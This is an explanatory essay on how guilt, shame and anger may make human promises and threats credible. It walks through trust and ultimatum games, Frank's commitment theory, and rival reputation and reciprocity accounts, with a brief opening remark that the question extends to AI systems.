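# Guilt, shame and anger as commitment devices: what makes promises and threats credible in people and in AI systems

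## Why a promise or threat can fail to be believed

A commitment problem arises when someone would gain by being believed but will later have no self-interested reason to do what they said. A builder who asks for payment in advance faces one. The customer would pay if sure of getting the house, but once paid, the builder has less reason to finish it. Economists call a promise or threat credible when others have good reason to expect the speaker to carry it out. Contracts and courts make many promises credible, but they don't cover many others. Since the 1980s some economists and psychologists have argued that guilt and anger make some of the remaining promises and threats credible, because people prone to these emotions will keep their word or hit back even at a loss. The question now extends to AI systems, which can promise and threaten as fluently as people do but may have nothing comparable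 to these emotions to make them follow through.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that promises and threats can be hard to believe because of timing. A promise or threat is often worth making only because it may change what the other person does. Once that person has acted, carrying it out can no longer influence their choice and only leaves whoever made it worse off.

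### A promise worth nothing

The problem arises in a simple game where an investor can keep 10 units of money or hand them to a trustee. If the investor hands them over, they triple to 30, and the trustee can then return 15 or keep everything. The interaction is one-shot, meaning that the two will never meet again and nobody else will learn what either of them did.

| What happens | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with |
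|---|---|---|
| The investor keeps the money | 10 | 0 |
| The investor invests, the trustee returns 15 | 15 | 15 |
| The investor invests, the trustee keeps everything | 0 | 30 |

Suppose the trustee promises beforehand to return 15. If she cares only about money, she will keep all 30 once she has it, because the promise doesn't change what she gains by keeping it. The investor can foresee this, so he expects to get nothing back and keeps his 10. If he had invested and she had shared, he would have been 5 better off and she would have been 15 better off, so the trustee's freedom to cheat hurts her more than it hurts him.

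An investor is seldom certain that a trustee is selfish. If he thinks she will repay with probability *p*, investing brings him 15*p* on average, compared with a certain 10 if he doesn't invest. He should therefore invest only if *p* exceeds two thirds. In a population where half the people cheat, investing would bring him only 7.5 on average, so even an honest trustee gets no investment.

Now suppose the trustee would feel guilty if she promised to share the money and then kept it, and that this guilt would be as bad for her as losing an amount *g*. Keeping all 30 is then worth 30 − *g* to her, while returning 15 still leaves her with 15, so she returns 15 whenever *g* is greater than 15. If *g* is 20, keeping everything is worth only 10 to her, so her promise is credible. She ends up with 15, whereas a trustee whom nobody trusts gets nothing, and she never feels the guilt because she keeps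 her word.

This works only if the trustee's conscience is legible, meaning that others can detect it before they decide whether to rely on it. If the investor can't tell a trustee with a strong conscience from one with none, he has to guess, and he should invest only if more than two thirds of trustees have a *g* above 15.

People do not play the game as the selfish calculation predicts. The economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the best-known version in 1995, and EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* summarizes the results. In 32 anonymous pairs of University of Minnesota undergraduates, each player started with $10. Investors could send any part of theirs, the experimenters tripled it, and trustees could return as much or as little as they liked. Thirty of the 32 investors sent something, $5.16 on average. Of the 28 trustees whose partners had sent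 more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. The average repayment was $4.66, so investors lost about fifty cents on average. Many of these trustees clearly did not act selfishly, but the investors had no way of telling which ones would.

### A threat that costs the person who makes it

Threats have the same problem. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide 10 units between himself and a responder. If the responder rejects the suggestion, both get nothing. Suppose the responder announces in advance that he will reject anything less than 5, but the proposer still offers him 1. Carrying out the threat would cost the responder 1, and rejecting an offer of 4 would cost him 4. A proposer who believes the responder cares only about money will therefore ignore the announcement and offer the smallest possible amount.

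Anger changes the responder's payoffs much as guilt changes the trustee's. Suppose refusing an insulting offer is worth *a* to an angry responder. He will reject any offer smaller than *a*, so if offers come in whole units, his threat to refuse everything under 5 becomes credible once *a* is above 4. A proposer who knows this offers 5, because half the money is better than none. If the proposer suspects a bluff, he can keep a safe 5 or gamble on keeping 9, and he should offer 5 if he thinks the chance of rejection is above four in nine.

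A trustee who makes a believable promise must hand over 15 every time it works, whereas a responder whose threat works never has to reject an offer. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which began the modern study of these problems, argued that the more certain it is that someone would carry out a threat, the less likely they are to need to. The danger is that when a threat fails, both sides would like to undo the commitment, and a real commitment is hard to undo. A responder whose bad temper usually earns him 5 will sometimes get 0 because a proposer has misread him.

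Here too, laboratory behaviour departs from the selfish prediction. In its review of the field, *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) notes that responders often refuse offers below half even when nobody has made a threat.

### Cheap talk and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and it binds no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a landowner who wants his neighbour's plot at a low price and threatens to build a stinking sewage plant next to it unless she sells. The plant would ruin his own land too, so she can ignore him. The threat becomes credible only if he first signs a contract to supply local farmers with treated sewage, with a clause releasing him if he enlarges his plot, because he must then build the plant if she refuses to sell.

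In the prisoner's dilemma, both players have a reason to break their word. In Myerson's version, each player gets 30 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 50 and the friendly one gets 0. Whatever the other does, a player gains 20 by being aggressive and reduces the other's payoff by 30. Two selfish players who meet once therefore end with 20 each, even if they agreed beforehand to be friendly. Adding a second round does not help. One player might offer to be friendly in the second round if the other is friendly in the first, but because the second round is the last, that player will have no reason to keep the promise.

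Talk alone is sometimes enough. Myerson also describes a game in which a player facing a friendly partner earns 50 by being friendly and only 40 by being aggressive, so two players who agree to be friendly, and who believe each other, will both keep the agreement without enforcement. Talk fails when the speaker will later do better by going back on their word, which is common in ordinary business. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007), an experimental study of promises in a trust game, observes that many transactions are neither simultaneous nor cheap to enforce, so one party has to act first without knowing whether the other will follow through.

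### Binding oneself by ordinary means

A commitment device is anything that makes a later action certain or likely by removing the alternative or attaching a penalty to it. Schelling gathered many examples and saw the paradox that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of his own freedom. His main illustration is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Saying that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, because the seller knows he would pay more. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. If the seller can see the bet, she does best to accept $16,000.

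Burning a bridge is the crudest form of the same manoeuvre. An army that has cut off its own retreat has to fight, and an enemy who saw the bridge burn knows this.

Promises need commitment devices too, and the person a device constrains may be the one who most wants it. Companies have a legal right to be sued, which benefits them because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. Rulers once exchanged hostages, so that breaking an agreement put someone dear to them at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a modern example involving two poachers. One drives an antelope towards the other, who shoots it, loads it on a truck and could then drive off. If the first poacher fits the truck with an alarm that only he can switch off, his partner has to wait for him. The partner should welcome the alarm, because without it there would be no hunt.

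The arrangements that make promises credible require things that people sometimes lack. Schelling describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would release his prisoner if he could be sure the prisoner wouldn't inform on him. The prisoner would promise anything, but no court will enforce the promise. If he has a guilty secret, he can confess it and so give the kidnapper a hold over him. If he has none, Schelling suggests, he might commit some shameful act on the spot. Similar problems arise in more ordinary cases. A contractor without assets can't pay damages, a voter who sells his vote in a secret ballot can't prove that he delivered it, and someone with no audience has no reputation to stake. The house buyer's bet can also fail, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to call it off.

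Other commitment devices cost too much to use. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells two cases from the economist Robert Frank. A farmer wants to deter a neighbour from letting cattle stray into his wheat, but a lawsuit would cost more than the wheat is worth, and the neighbour can work that out. Two friends consider opening a restaurant, where one would cook and the other would keep the accounts. Each could easily cheat the other, the cook by overstating what the food cost and the bookkeeper by doctoring the books.

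People who expect to deal with each other again can often do without a commitment device. Schelling imagines two donors who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each might be tempted to let the other pay first and then back out, so they split the sum into small instalments, and neither risks more than one at a time. This protects each instalment except the last, because backing out then forfeits no later ones. A one-shot interaction has the same problem, since no future dealings depend on it.

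Courts can hold people to contracts, but Myerson points out that we then have to explain what commits officials to punishing those who break contracts and sparing those who keep them. His answer is that officials who did otherwise would lose their privileged positions, so their commitment also depends on continuing relationships. Schelling thought it remarkable that there is no simple, universal way to commit oneself.

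### Guilt, shame and anger

Schelling mentions in passing a device that needs no law, assets or audience. A person making a threat could pretend to want revenge so much that it outweighs the harm he would suffer by carrying out the threat. Schelling thought this option was probably "most readily available to the truly revengeful." In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) developed that kind of possibility into a theory of why people have a conscience.

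In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, Fessler and Quintelier distinguish objective commitment, where backing out brings costs from the outside world, from subjective commitment, where the costs arise inside the person, mostly as unpleasant emotion. They object to calling emotions commitment devices because they define a device as something a person does on purpose to make a commitment hold. Treating guilt as a device, they argue, splits the person into a strategist and a separate self that feels. This is a reasonable point about deliberate planning, since nobody decides to have a conscience the way they decide to sign a lease. But a guilt cost of *g* affects the trustee's calculation in the same way as a fine of equal size, and the broader definition of a device reflects that similarity.

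Guilt is distress at having wronged someone, and it moves a person to avoid the wrong or repair it. Shame is a person's distress that others think less of them, or are likely to. Anger is the response to being wronged that moves a person to retaliate, even when retaliating leaves them worse off. The trust game can produce all three. A trustee who keeps the 30, certain that nobody will find out, may feel guilt but has no occasion for shame. If she returned the 15 but a rumour says that she kept it, she may feel ashamed even though she has nothing to feel guilty about. The investor who got nothing back is angry. Some psychologists distinguish guilt from shame differently, with guilt directed at the deed and shame at the whole self, but whether other people may find out matters more for the credibility of promises. Fear of guilt can restrain a trustee who is sure of her secrecy, while fear of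 shame restrains her only to the extent that she thinks someone may find out.

A person's motive for acting on an emotion can differ from the emotion's evolutionary function, which is the effect that led natural selection to favour it. Reed and DeScioli illustrate this with disgust, whose function is protection from infection. People avoided putrid water long before anyone knew about microbes, and they still recoil from a dead cockroach that they know to be sterile. Their motive is revulsion, which they can feel without ever thinking about infection.

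The cost *g* in the trust game describes only the trustee's motive. A trustee who returns 15 because she could not bear to cheat someone may not know that a conscience attracts investors. Even if guilt evolved because it attracts them, her honesty is still sincere, and her sincerity is not evidence against the theory. An evolved response can also occur where it serves no purpose, as when the sterile cockroach causes disgust although it carries no disease. Guilt towards a stranger she will never see again might be doing what it evolved to do, or it might have evolved for dealings with neighbours and be misfiring. She would feel the same either way, so asking her cannot settle which it is.

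## The case that guilt and anger evolved to bind people to their word

The commitment account is the view that guilt and anger evolved because a person known to have them can make credible promises and threats. Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988), which made the idea widely known, introduces it with a hypothetical theft. Jones owns a $200 leather briefcase that Smith wants. If Smith steals it and Jones presses charges, Jones will get the briefcase back and Smith will spend 60 days in jail, but the day in court will cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. Jones would therefore be $100 better off forgetting about the briefcase, and because he is about to move to a distant city, he has no reason to make an example of Smith. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about his material interests, Smith can ignore any threat to prosecute.

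Now suppose that theft makes Jones so angry that he would give up a day's pay, or even a week's, to see the thief punished. If Smith knows this, he will leave the briefcase alone, and Jones will never have to go to court.

In this argument, anger changes what Jones wants when he has to choose between prosecuting Smith and letting the matter drop. Smith can tell beforehand that Jones is like this, so he decides not to steal from him. Guilt works the same way, except that it attracts people instead of deterring them. Someone who feels bad about cheating, and whom others can recognize as such, will get offers of partnership that a known cheat won't.

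Neither emotion has to help on every occasion to be useful overall. Jones's temper saves him $200 whenever it deters a thief and costs him $100 whenever a thief ignores it and he goes to court, so it is worth having if it deters more than one thief in three. When failures do more harm, a temper has to deter more often to be worth having. Frank describes the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia who killed each other's members for more than 35 years, though either family could have ended the feud at any time by not avenging the latest attack. On the commitment account, such feuds happen when a generally useful disposition fails to deter.

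### Anger and gratitude as responses

Frank credits earlier writers with the idea, citing a short paper that Schelling published in 1978, a fuller statement by the economist George Akerlof in 1983, and work by Jack Hirshleifer, Amartya Sen and David Gauthier. He thought none of them explained how other people could detect the disposition.

In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, Hirshleifer (1987) worked out what kind of emotion could bind people to their word. He built on the economist Gary Becker's claim that even a selfish child will behave well towards a loving parent who controls the family's money, because anything that reduces the family's income also reduces what the parent can later give. This works only if the parent acts last. Hirshleifer had made this point in 1977 with the example of King Lear, who gave his kingdom to his daughters while he was still alive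 and then had nothing left to withhold.

Hirshleifer distinguishes passions, such as anger and gratitude, which depend on what the other person has just done, from affections, such as love, which don't. Myerson's version of the prisoner's dilemma shows why the distinction matters when the second player sees the first player's move before replying. A selfish second player will answer friendliness with aggression, which gets her 50 instead of 30, so the first player is aggressive too, and both end up with 20. A second player whose love for everyone makes her friendly whatever happens does even worse, because the first player can be aggressive without retaliation, taking 50 and leaving her nothing.

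Suppose instead that the second player is grateful when someone is friendly to her, and that returning the favour is worth more than 20 to her. She will answer friendliness with friendliness and aggression with aggression. The first player now chooses between 30 and 20, so he opens with a friendly move and both get 30. Guilt has the same effect if she feels it when she betrays someone who trusted her, but not every time she refuses to help.

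### What it costs to check a partner

Gratitude helps the second player only if the first player knows about it. Frank's model shows what happens to a population of honest and dishonest people when telling them apart takes time or effort.

In the model, cooperators have enough conscience never to cheat, while defectors cheat whenever they can. People pair up for a single interaction. Two cooperators get 4 each and two defectors get 2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

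If the two types look exactly alike, people pair up at random. Let *h* be the proportion of cooperators in the population. A cooperator gets 4*h* on average, and a defector gets 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*), which equals 2 + 4*h*. Defectors are always 2 ahead, however many cooperators there are, so they have more offspring, and eventually the cooperators die out. If everyone can tell the types apart without effort, cooperators deal only with each other and get 4, defectors are left with each other and get 2, and the defectors eventually die out.

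In the intermediate case, suppose a cooperator can give up 1 unit of payoff to check potential partners and be certain of finding another cooperator. She then gets 4 − 1 = 3. If she doesn't check, she expects 4*h*, where *h* is the share of cooperators in the population. Checking is worthwhile when 3 is more than 4*h*, or when *h* is below 75%.

| Proportion of cooperators | Do cooperators check? | A cooperator expects | A defector expects |
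|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| 70% | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| 80% | No | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 90% | No | 3.6 | 5.6 |

When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they check potential partners. Defectors can then deal only with each other, and the proportion of cooperators rises. Above 75%, cooperators get a higher average payoff without checking, so they stop. Defectors can then exploit them freely, and the proportion of cooperators falls. The population therefore settles at 75% cooperators, where 4*h* = 3.

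Cheats never vanish from this population because the fewer there are, the less reason anyone has to look out for them. They leave every cooperator with 1 less than she would have in a world without cheats. Checking for them takes 1 from her payoff, and skipping the check loses her 1 on average, because she then has a one in four chance of missing out on 4.

The 75% depends on the numbers in the example. If a check costs *k*, cooperators are indifferent when 4*h* = 4 − *k*, so a check costing 0.4 would allow 90% of the population to be honest, and one costing 1.6 only 60%. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Living Economics' teaching summary of Frank's paper, concludes more generally that the proportion of defectors in a society rises with the cost of detecting character. Once a check costs more than 2, honesty collapses, because a cooperator who pays for it ends up with less than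 the 2 that defectors get from each other.

The model makes two important assumptions. The first is that some cooperators already exist, because a single honest person among cheats would have no honest partner to find. The second is that checking a potential partner always gives the right answer, so a defector who is checked cannot pass as a cooperator.

### Faking the signal

A defector has an incentive to pass as a cooperator, because he gets 6 if a cooperator takes him for honest and only 2 if cooperators recognize him. A calm person can also gain by faking a violent temper, since he will get the same respect as someone who really has one and can still back down if his bluff fails.

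Economists who study the evolution of preferences use models in which people can want anything, but success is measured in money or offspring. In a 2007 paper, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found that when people can see each other's preferences, a population can be stable only if its members do as well together as the game allows. They also found that when preferences are hidden, stable populations behave as selfish players would.

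The trust game from the previous section shows why. If investors can't tell honest trustees from dishonest ones, they trust both equally often, and the honest ones earn 15 each time while the dishonest ones earn 30. Now suppose investors trust only people who seem honest, and that honest trustees seem honest with probability *t* and dishonest ones with probability *f*. Honest trustees then earn 15*t* on average and dishonest ones 30*f*, so the honest ones earn more only if *t* is more than twice *f*. Investors can make some mistakes, but they have to judge honesty a good deal better than chance.

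The commitment account has to explain why people can't show the signs of a conscience without having one. Biologists know a similar problem from a thought experiment in which a gene gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. The gene could spread, until a mutant grew the beard without helping. Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, argues that if guilt causes both the honest behaviour and its visible sign, a mutation that removed the guilt would remove the sign as well.

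Frank relies on the principle, from the study of animal signals, that a signal can be trusted if it is hard to fake. A small toad cannot produce the deep croak of a large one, so rivals in the dark can judge a toad's size by its voice. People likewise have little control over blushing and some facial muscles. A blush may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but Frank argues that being known to blush is a great advantage to someone who needs to be trusted.

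The evidence that faces and voices give liars away is poor. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, notes that communication research has refuted most people's belief that liars show visible signs of insincerity. In a 2006 review of about 200 studies, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people who watched or listened to strangers believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies. If trustees' promises were no easier to judge, cheats would prosper. The economist Jason Collins, who otherwise admires Frank's book, points out in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012) that many psychopaths seem trustworthy, which suggests that faking emotion is not very hard.

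Judging someone's character may be easier than spotting a single lie. In 1993 Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk in groups of three for half an hour. Each then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the other two and predicted what they would do. About 74% of the choices were cooperative. Players cooperated 81% of the time when a partner expected them to, and cheated 57% of the time when a partner expected them to cheat, which is more than twice the overall rate of cheating. The predictions were clearly better than chance, but the figures imply that partners expected about six in ten cheats to cooperate, compared with nine in ten cooperators. That difference would be too small to make honesty more profitable than cheating in the trust game, where honest trustees have to be trusted twice as often as cheats. It would be enough if cheating brought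 20 instead of 30. This evidence suggests that people can recognize a conscience well enough to make honesty the more profitable choice when the temptation to cheat is modest, but not when it is large.

A person's past conduct may be a better guide to their honesty than their face. Frank observes that the rewards of cheating usually come at once, while the loss of reputation comes later, and that people tend to give too much weight to what is immediate. Someone who was honest only out of calculation would therefore sometimes give in to temptation and get caught. A long record of honesty suggests a motive stronger than calculation, and guilt is a good candidate because people feel it immediately. This argument makes the commitment account more plausible but also brings it closer to its main rival, the reputation account, which holds that moral emotions evolved to protect a person's standing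 with future partners. Collins suspects that if cheats fail mainly because people find them out, reputation matters more than emotional signals.

### Whether guilt changes the game

In *Emotions as Strategic Signals* (2004), the philosophers Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel object to the theory behind the account. They argue that Frank is committed to what Gauthier called constrained maximization, in which a rational person sticks to a cooperative plan even when breaking it would serve their aims better. They agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that this idea can't be made mathematically consistent, because the payoffs in a game are supposed to include everything the players care about. If someone would rather cooperate in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma, then the payoffs are wrong and the game is a different one.

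In Myerson's game, for instance, if guilt at betraying a friendly partner lowers a player's payoff by *g*, aggression is worth only 50 − *g* to her, and once *g* is above 20 she prefers the 30 she gets by being friendly. She still prefers aggression if her partner is aggressive. Two such players are in an assurance game, in which each wants to cooperate as long as the other does.

Ross and Dumouchel accept that emotions can commit people in assurance games, though not in prisoner's dilemmas. They also think that emotions are public signals, not inner states as Frank holds. The meaning of these signals depends on a culture's conventions, and their function is to help people settle which game they are playing. A partner who saw a display of guilt would then learn that both of them can treat their dealings as an assurance game.

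Frank replied in the same journal issue with *In Defense of Sincerity Detection*. Sincerity detection was the part of his theory he most needed to keep. His earlier writings already contain an answer to the charge of incoherence. In the briefcase example, Jones goes to court because he is angry and wants to see Smith punished. He is acting on his own preferences, even though doing so costs him money, and constrained maximization isn't needed to explain his choice. Ross and Dumouchel ended the exchange with *Sincerity is Just Consistency*.

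The evolutionary problem is still there whether we call the game a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and guilt doesn't change the material payoffs. Betraying a friendly partner still brings 50, and sparing them brings 30. A guilty player can recover the missing 20 only if other people treat her better because of what she is like, so they have to be able to detect it. The disagreement about what an emotion is matters more. If guilt is a public signal, it is harder to see why it should restrain someone who is sure that nobody will find out.

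### Commitment without repetition or kinship

Most theories of how cooperation evolved rely on mechanisms other than commitment. One is repetition, where people cooperate today because their partner can reward or punish them tomorrow. Another is population structure, which includes kinship. A gene for helping can spread if those who receive the help are likely to carry it too. In *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank's book* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), the economist Matthijs van Veelen explains why he and his colleague Aslıhan Akdeniz think commitment is a separate mechanism that researchers, himself included, have neglected.

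Repetition and population structure can't easily explain why people cooperate so much more than other animals. Hunter-gatherer groups are structured much like those of other primates, and many primates also deal with the same partners repeatedly. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that the kind of games people play sets them apart. When people make a living with tools, plans and joint projects, one person often has to act before another, as in the trust game. This creates commitment problems that other species rarely face. People can also imagine what someone else wants, which they must be able to do to anticipate a trustee's guilt or a victim's anger.

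Akdeniz and van Veelen also find that the older theories do not fit behaviour in experiments well. If people had evolved to be kind to others, a responder in the ultimatum game would accept a low offer, since refusing it hurts both players. If they had evolved to be spiteful, trustees would return nothing. People's willingness to help or harm depends on what the other person has done and could have done. Sally Blount found in 1995 that responders are less likely to reject a low offer if a computer generated it. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found that responders reject an unequal split less often when the proposer's only alternative was even more unequal. James Cox reported in 2004 that trustees return more money when an investor chose to send it than when the experimenters gave them the same sum.

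We would expect these patterns from the passions Hirshleifer described. A threat is useful only if the other person can avoid the punishment by behaving better, so it makes sense for anger to depend on whether they had a choice. A general preference for equality would not explain the difference, because the money on offer is the same in each case.

Commitment might also help to explain friendship. Suppose two friends each have an even chance of getting 3 or 0. If only one is lucky, that friend can help the other, and both then have 2. The lucky friend always loses 1 by helping. But before they know their luck, each can expect 1.75 if both are certain to help and only 1.5 if neither will. Both therefore do better if each cares enough about the other to help, and each has good reason to find out whether the other's affection is sincere. People often say "you would have done the same for me"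 to friends who will never have the chance, which makes far more sense if what matters is the friend's disposition than if help is repayment for past favours.

Commitment does not always benefit other people. A trustee's conscience makes both players better off, but a responder's temper only gets him a larger share of the same sum. A gangster known for burning down the shops of people who don't pay him has a very effective commitment, and it makes everyone around him poorer. When people can choose whom to deal with, investors look for trustees with a conscience, but proposers would rather avoid responders who reject low offers. Anger is therefore most valuable against people who can't go elsewhere, or against thieves and other aggressors whom one wants to keep away.

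The argument does not solve the problem of faking. Akdeniz and van Veelen infer from people's behaviour that evolution must have found some way to make commitment possible, and they expect a permanent struggle between those who are truly committed, those who pretend to be, and those trying to tell the difference. There is some direct evidence that people can tell the difference. In one experiment, subjects who saw only photographs of responders guessed better than chance which of them had rejected an unfair offer. But the rival accounts are also meant to explain the rejections and repayments, so this behaviour alone can't show which account is right.

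### Models in which guilt has to evolve

Frank's model starts with people who have a conscience and calculates how many of them will survive. More recent models represent guilt itself and are used to study when it could spread. Most of them use a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and guilt usually takes effect after a player has done wrong.

The philosophers Sarita Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor used models to study guilt that leads people to apologize. Players sometimes cheat by mistake, and a partner who treats every mistake as deliberate will stop cooperating for good. An apology can restore cooperation, but if it requires no sacrifice, a cheat can apologize after each betrayal and keep cheating. Guilt solves this problem if it makes an apology more believable or makes the person apologizing sacrifice more. Rosenstock and O'Connor found that guilty apology is most likely to evolve where people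 interact for a long time, apologizing requires a small or moderate sacrifice, and guilt is hard to fake.

Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and their colleagues modeled guilt as a running count of a player's offences. When the count reaches a threshold, the player must lower it by apologizing or by self-punishment, either of which reduces the player's payoff. Han (2022) summarizes the result in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*. Players who relieve their guilt regardless of how their partners feel soon lose out to players who feel no guilt. Cooperation thrives only when players act on their guilt just with partners who are prepared to do the same.

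A later model shows how this happens. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) simulates players who meet for ten rounds. In one version of the game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 2. Some players never feel guilty and always cheat. Others cheat in the first round, pay a cost for feeling guilty, and cooperate from then on. If a player who feels guilt meets one who doesn't, she loses 9 over the remaining nine rounds, plus the cost of her guilt, while the cheat gains 18.

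A player with what Cimpeanu and colleagues call social guilt feels guilty only if her partner does too. She goes on cheating against an unfeeling cheat and so avoids being exploited, but with someone like herself she enjoys nine rounds of cooperation. The drawback is that she has to pay to find out what her partner feels. In a population where anyone can meet anyone, social guilt can hold its own against unfeeling cheats if

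γ + 11γₛ < 9,

where γ is the cost of feeling guilty and γₛ is the cost of reading a partner's guilt. The cost of reading others counts eleven times in this condition, mainly because a player who meets a cheat has to keep paying it in every round. Guilt also has to hurt enough. If its cost is well below that of cooperating, players who feel guilty and carry on cheating anyway do better than those who reform. Cooperation was most common when guilt cost about as much as cooperating did.

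Even then, social guilt doesn't stay dominant. Once most players have it, a player who saves the effort of reading her partner's feelings does slightly better, because nearly everyone she meets is repentant anyway. As such players spread, cheats who feel no guilt return to exploit them, which makes social guilt useful again. Cheats survive in Frank's model for much the same reason, since cooperators there also stop checking once most of their partners are honest.

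The result changes when players deal only with their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 players on a grid, each with four neighbours, and 1,000 players on a network in which a few had very many connections. Players with similar strategies formed clusters, so those prone to guilt mostly met each other, and cheats could reach only those at the edges of a cluster. Guilt then survived even when it reduced a player's payoff by much more than before. On the uneven network, even players who felt guilty without regard to their partners became common when cooperation was valuable enough.

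These simulations make it more plausible that guilt could evolve, but they only partly support the commitment account. The players meet repeatedly, and clustering is a form of population structure, so guilt here benefits from the mechanisms that Akdeniz and van Veelen want to do without. Guilt also doesn't make a promise credible in advance, because every guilt-prone player in the model begins by cheating. Reading a partner's guilt lowers a player's payoff, but the reading is always correct, and the model includes no players who display guilt without losing payoff themselves. Rosenstock and O'Connor did include players who apologize and go on cheating, and how easily guilt evolved in their models depended on how hard it was for those players to fake remorse.

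## The rival case: emotions that guard reputation, or misfire with strangers

According to the main rivals of the commitment account, guilt and anger evolved for dealing with people one would meet again or who might hear what one had done, and a conscience towards strangers is a side effect.

### Guilt and anger in repeated exchange

The biologist Robert Trivers began this line of thought in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971) with the example of a drowning man. The man has a one in two chance of dying if nobody helps. If a passer-by jumps in, there is a one in twenty chance that both will drown. If the two will never meet again, natural selection favours passers-by who stay on the bank. But if they are likely to swap roles one day, helping each other cuts each one's chance of dying from one in two to about one in ten, which is one in twenty as the rescuer plus one in twenty as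 the person rescued.

The arrangement fails if the rescued man later refuses to help his rescuer, and Trivers argued that several emotions evolved to prevent this. Anger stops people from continuing to help someone who never helps back, and it threatens the cheat with the loss of future help or with violence. Guilt is useful to the cheat when his partner has discovered the cheating or probably will. If she breaks off relations, he loses years of help in exchange for one gain. Guilt moves him to make amends and behave better, which also spares her the loss of a useful relationship. Trivers expected some people to fake guilt and others to become good at spotting the fakes.

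In Trivers's account, guilt repairs an existing relationship, whereas in Frank's theory it gets people chosen as partners in the first place. Trivers's account has difficulty explaining generosity toward strangers. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a foreign restaurant she will never visit again. The law doesn't require the tip, the waiter isn't a relative, and nobody she knows is there to see it.

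### The chance of meeting again

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, answer that nobody can be certain an encounter is one-shot while both people are alive. Someone who mistakes a future partner for a stranger loses everything the relationship would have brought, which can be far more than the one favour wasted by the opposite mistake. Suppose doing a favour means giving up 1 unit now and getting 10 if the other person returns. The favour is then worth doing whenever the chance of a return is above one in ten, so a person who is 85% sure of never seeing someone again should still do it.

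In *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, Delton and Krasnow (2014) imagine a tired traveller who refuses to share a cab at the airport. At a job interview the next day, he finds that the head of the department is the man he turned away.

Delton and colleagues used simulations to see whether natural selection would favour this kind of caution. In each generation, 500 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, some pairs for one round and others for several. Every agent first received a clue about which kind of game it was in and combined it with the known frequency of each kind to form the most accurate belief possible. Agents who chose to cooperate played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying their partner's last move. The rest defected in every round. Each run lasted 10,000 generations. At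 the start, agents almost never cooperated when they believed the game was one-shot, but this tendency could mutate, and agents with higher payoffs had more offspring.

In one set of runs, half the games were one-shot, and an agent that cooperated lost 1 point while its partner gained 3. Agents who believed they were in a one-shot game were wrong 16% of the time. They nevertheless evolved to cooperate 87% of the time when repeated games averaged five rounds, and 96% when they averaged ten. With clearer clues, the belief was wrong only 7% of the time, and agents who held it still cooperated 47% of the time in the ten-round version.

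The payoffs explain these results. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, cooperating for ten rounds earns 20, while defecting earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. A player who mistakes a repeated game for a one-shot game therefore loses 17, while one who makes the opposite mistake loses only 1. Cooperating is the better choice if the chance that the game is repeated exceeds one in eighteen, or about 6%. A 16% chance is well above that threshold, and a 7% chance is just above it.

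In other simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the evidence they required before forming a belief could evolve. They evolved to require strong evidence before concluding that a game was one-shot. As a result, they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

The agents with accurate beliefs resemble a person with a conscience. They knew the game was probably one-shot and cooperated anyway, much as a trustee may know she will never see the investor again and still be unable to keep his money. Delton and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply to secrecy, because someone who feels sure that nobody is watching may be wrong. If exposure would cost the trustee 150 in lost dealings with other people, keeping the extra 15 pays only when the chance of exposure is below one in ten. Guilt could then have evolved to protect people from overconfidence,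 and it would do so even if nobody else could detect their guilt.

### How far uncertainty explains generosity

Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, dispute both what this kind of explanation shows and how robust it is. An agent who correctly estimates a 16% chance that the game will be repeated, and cooperates, has made a good bet rather than a mistake. The model therefore gives no reason to expect people to hold biased beliefs about strangers. It also doesn't predict generosity from someone who correctly believes that the chance of meeting again is close to zero.

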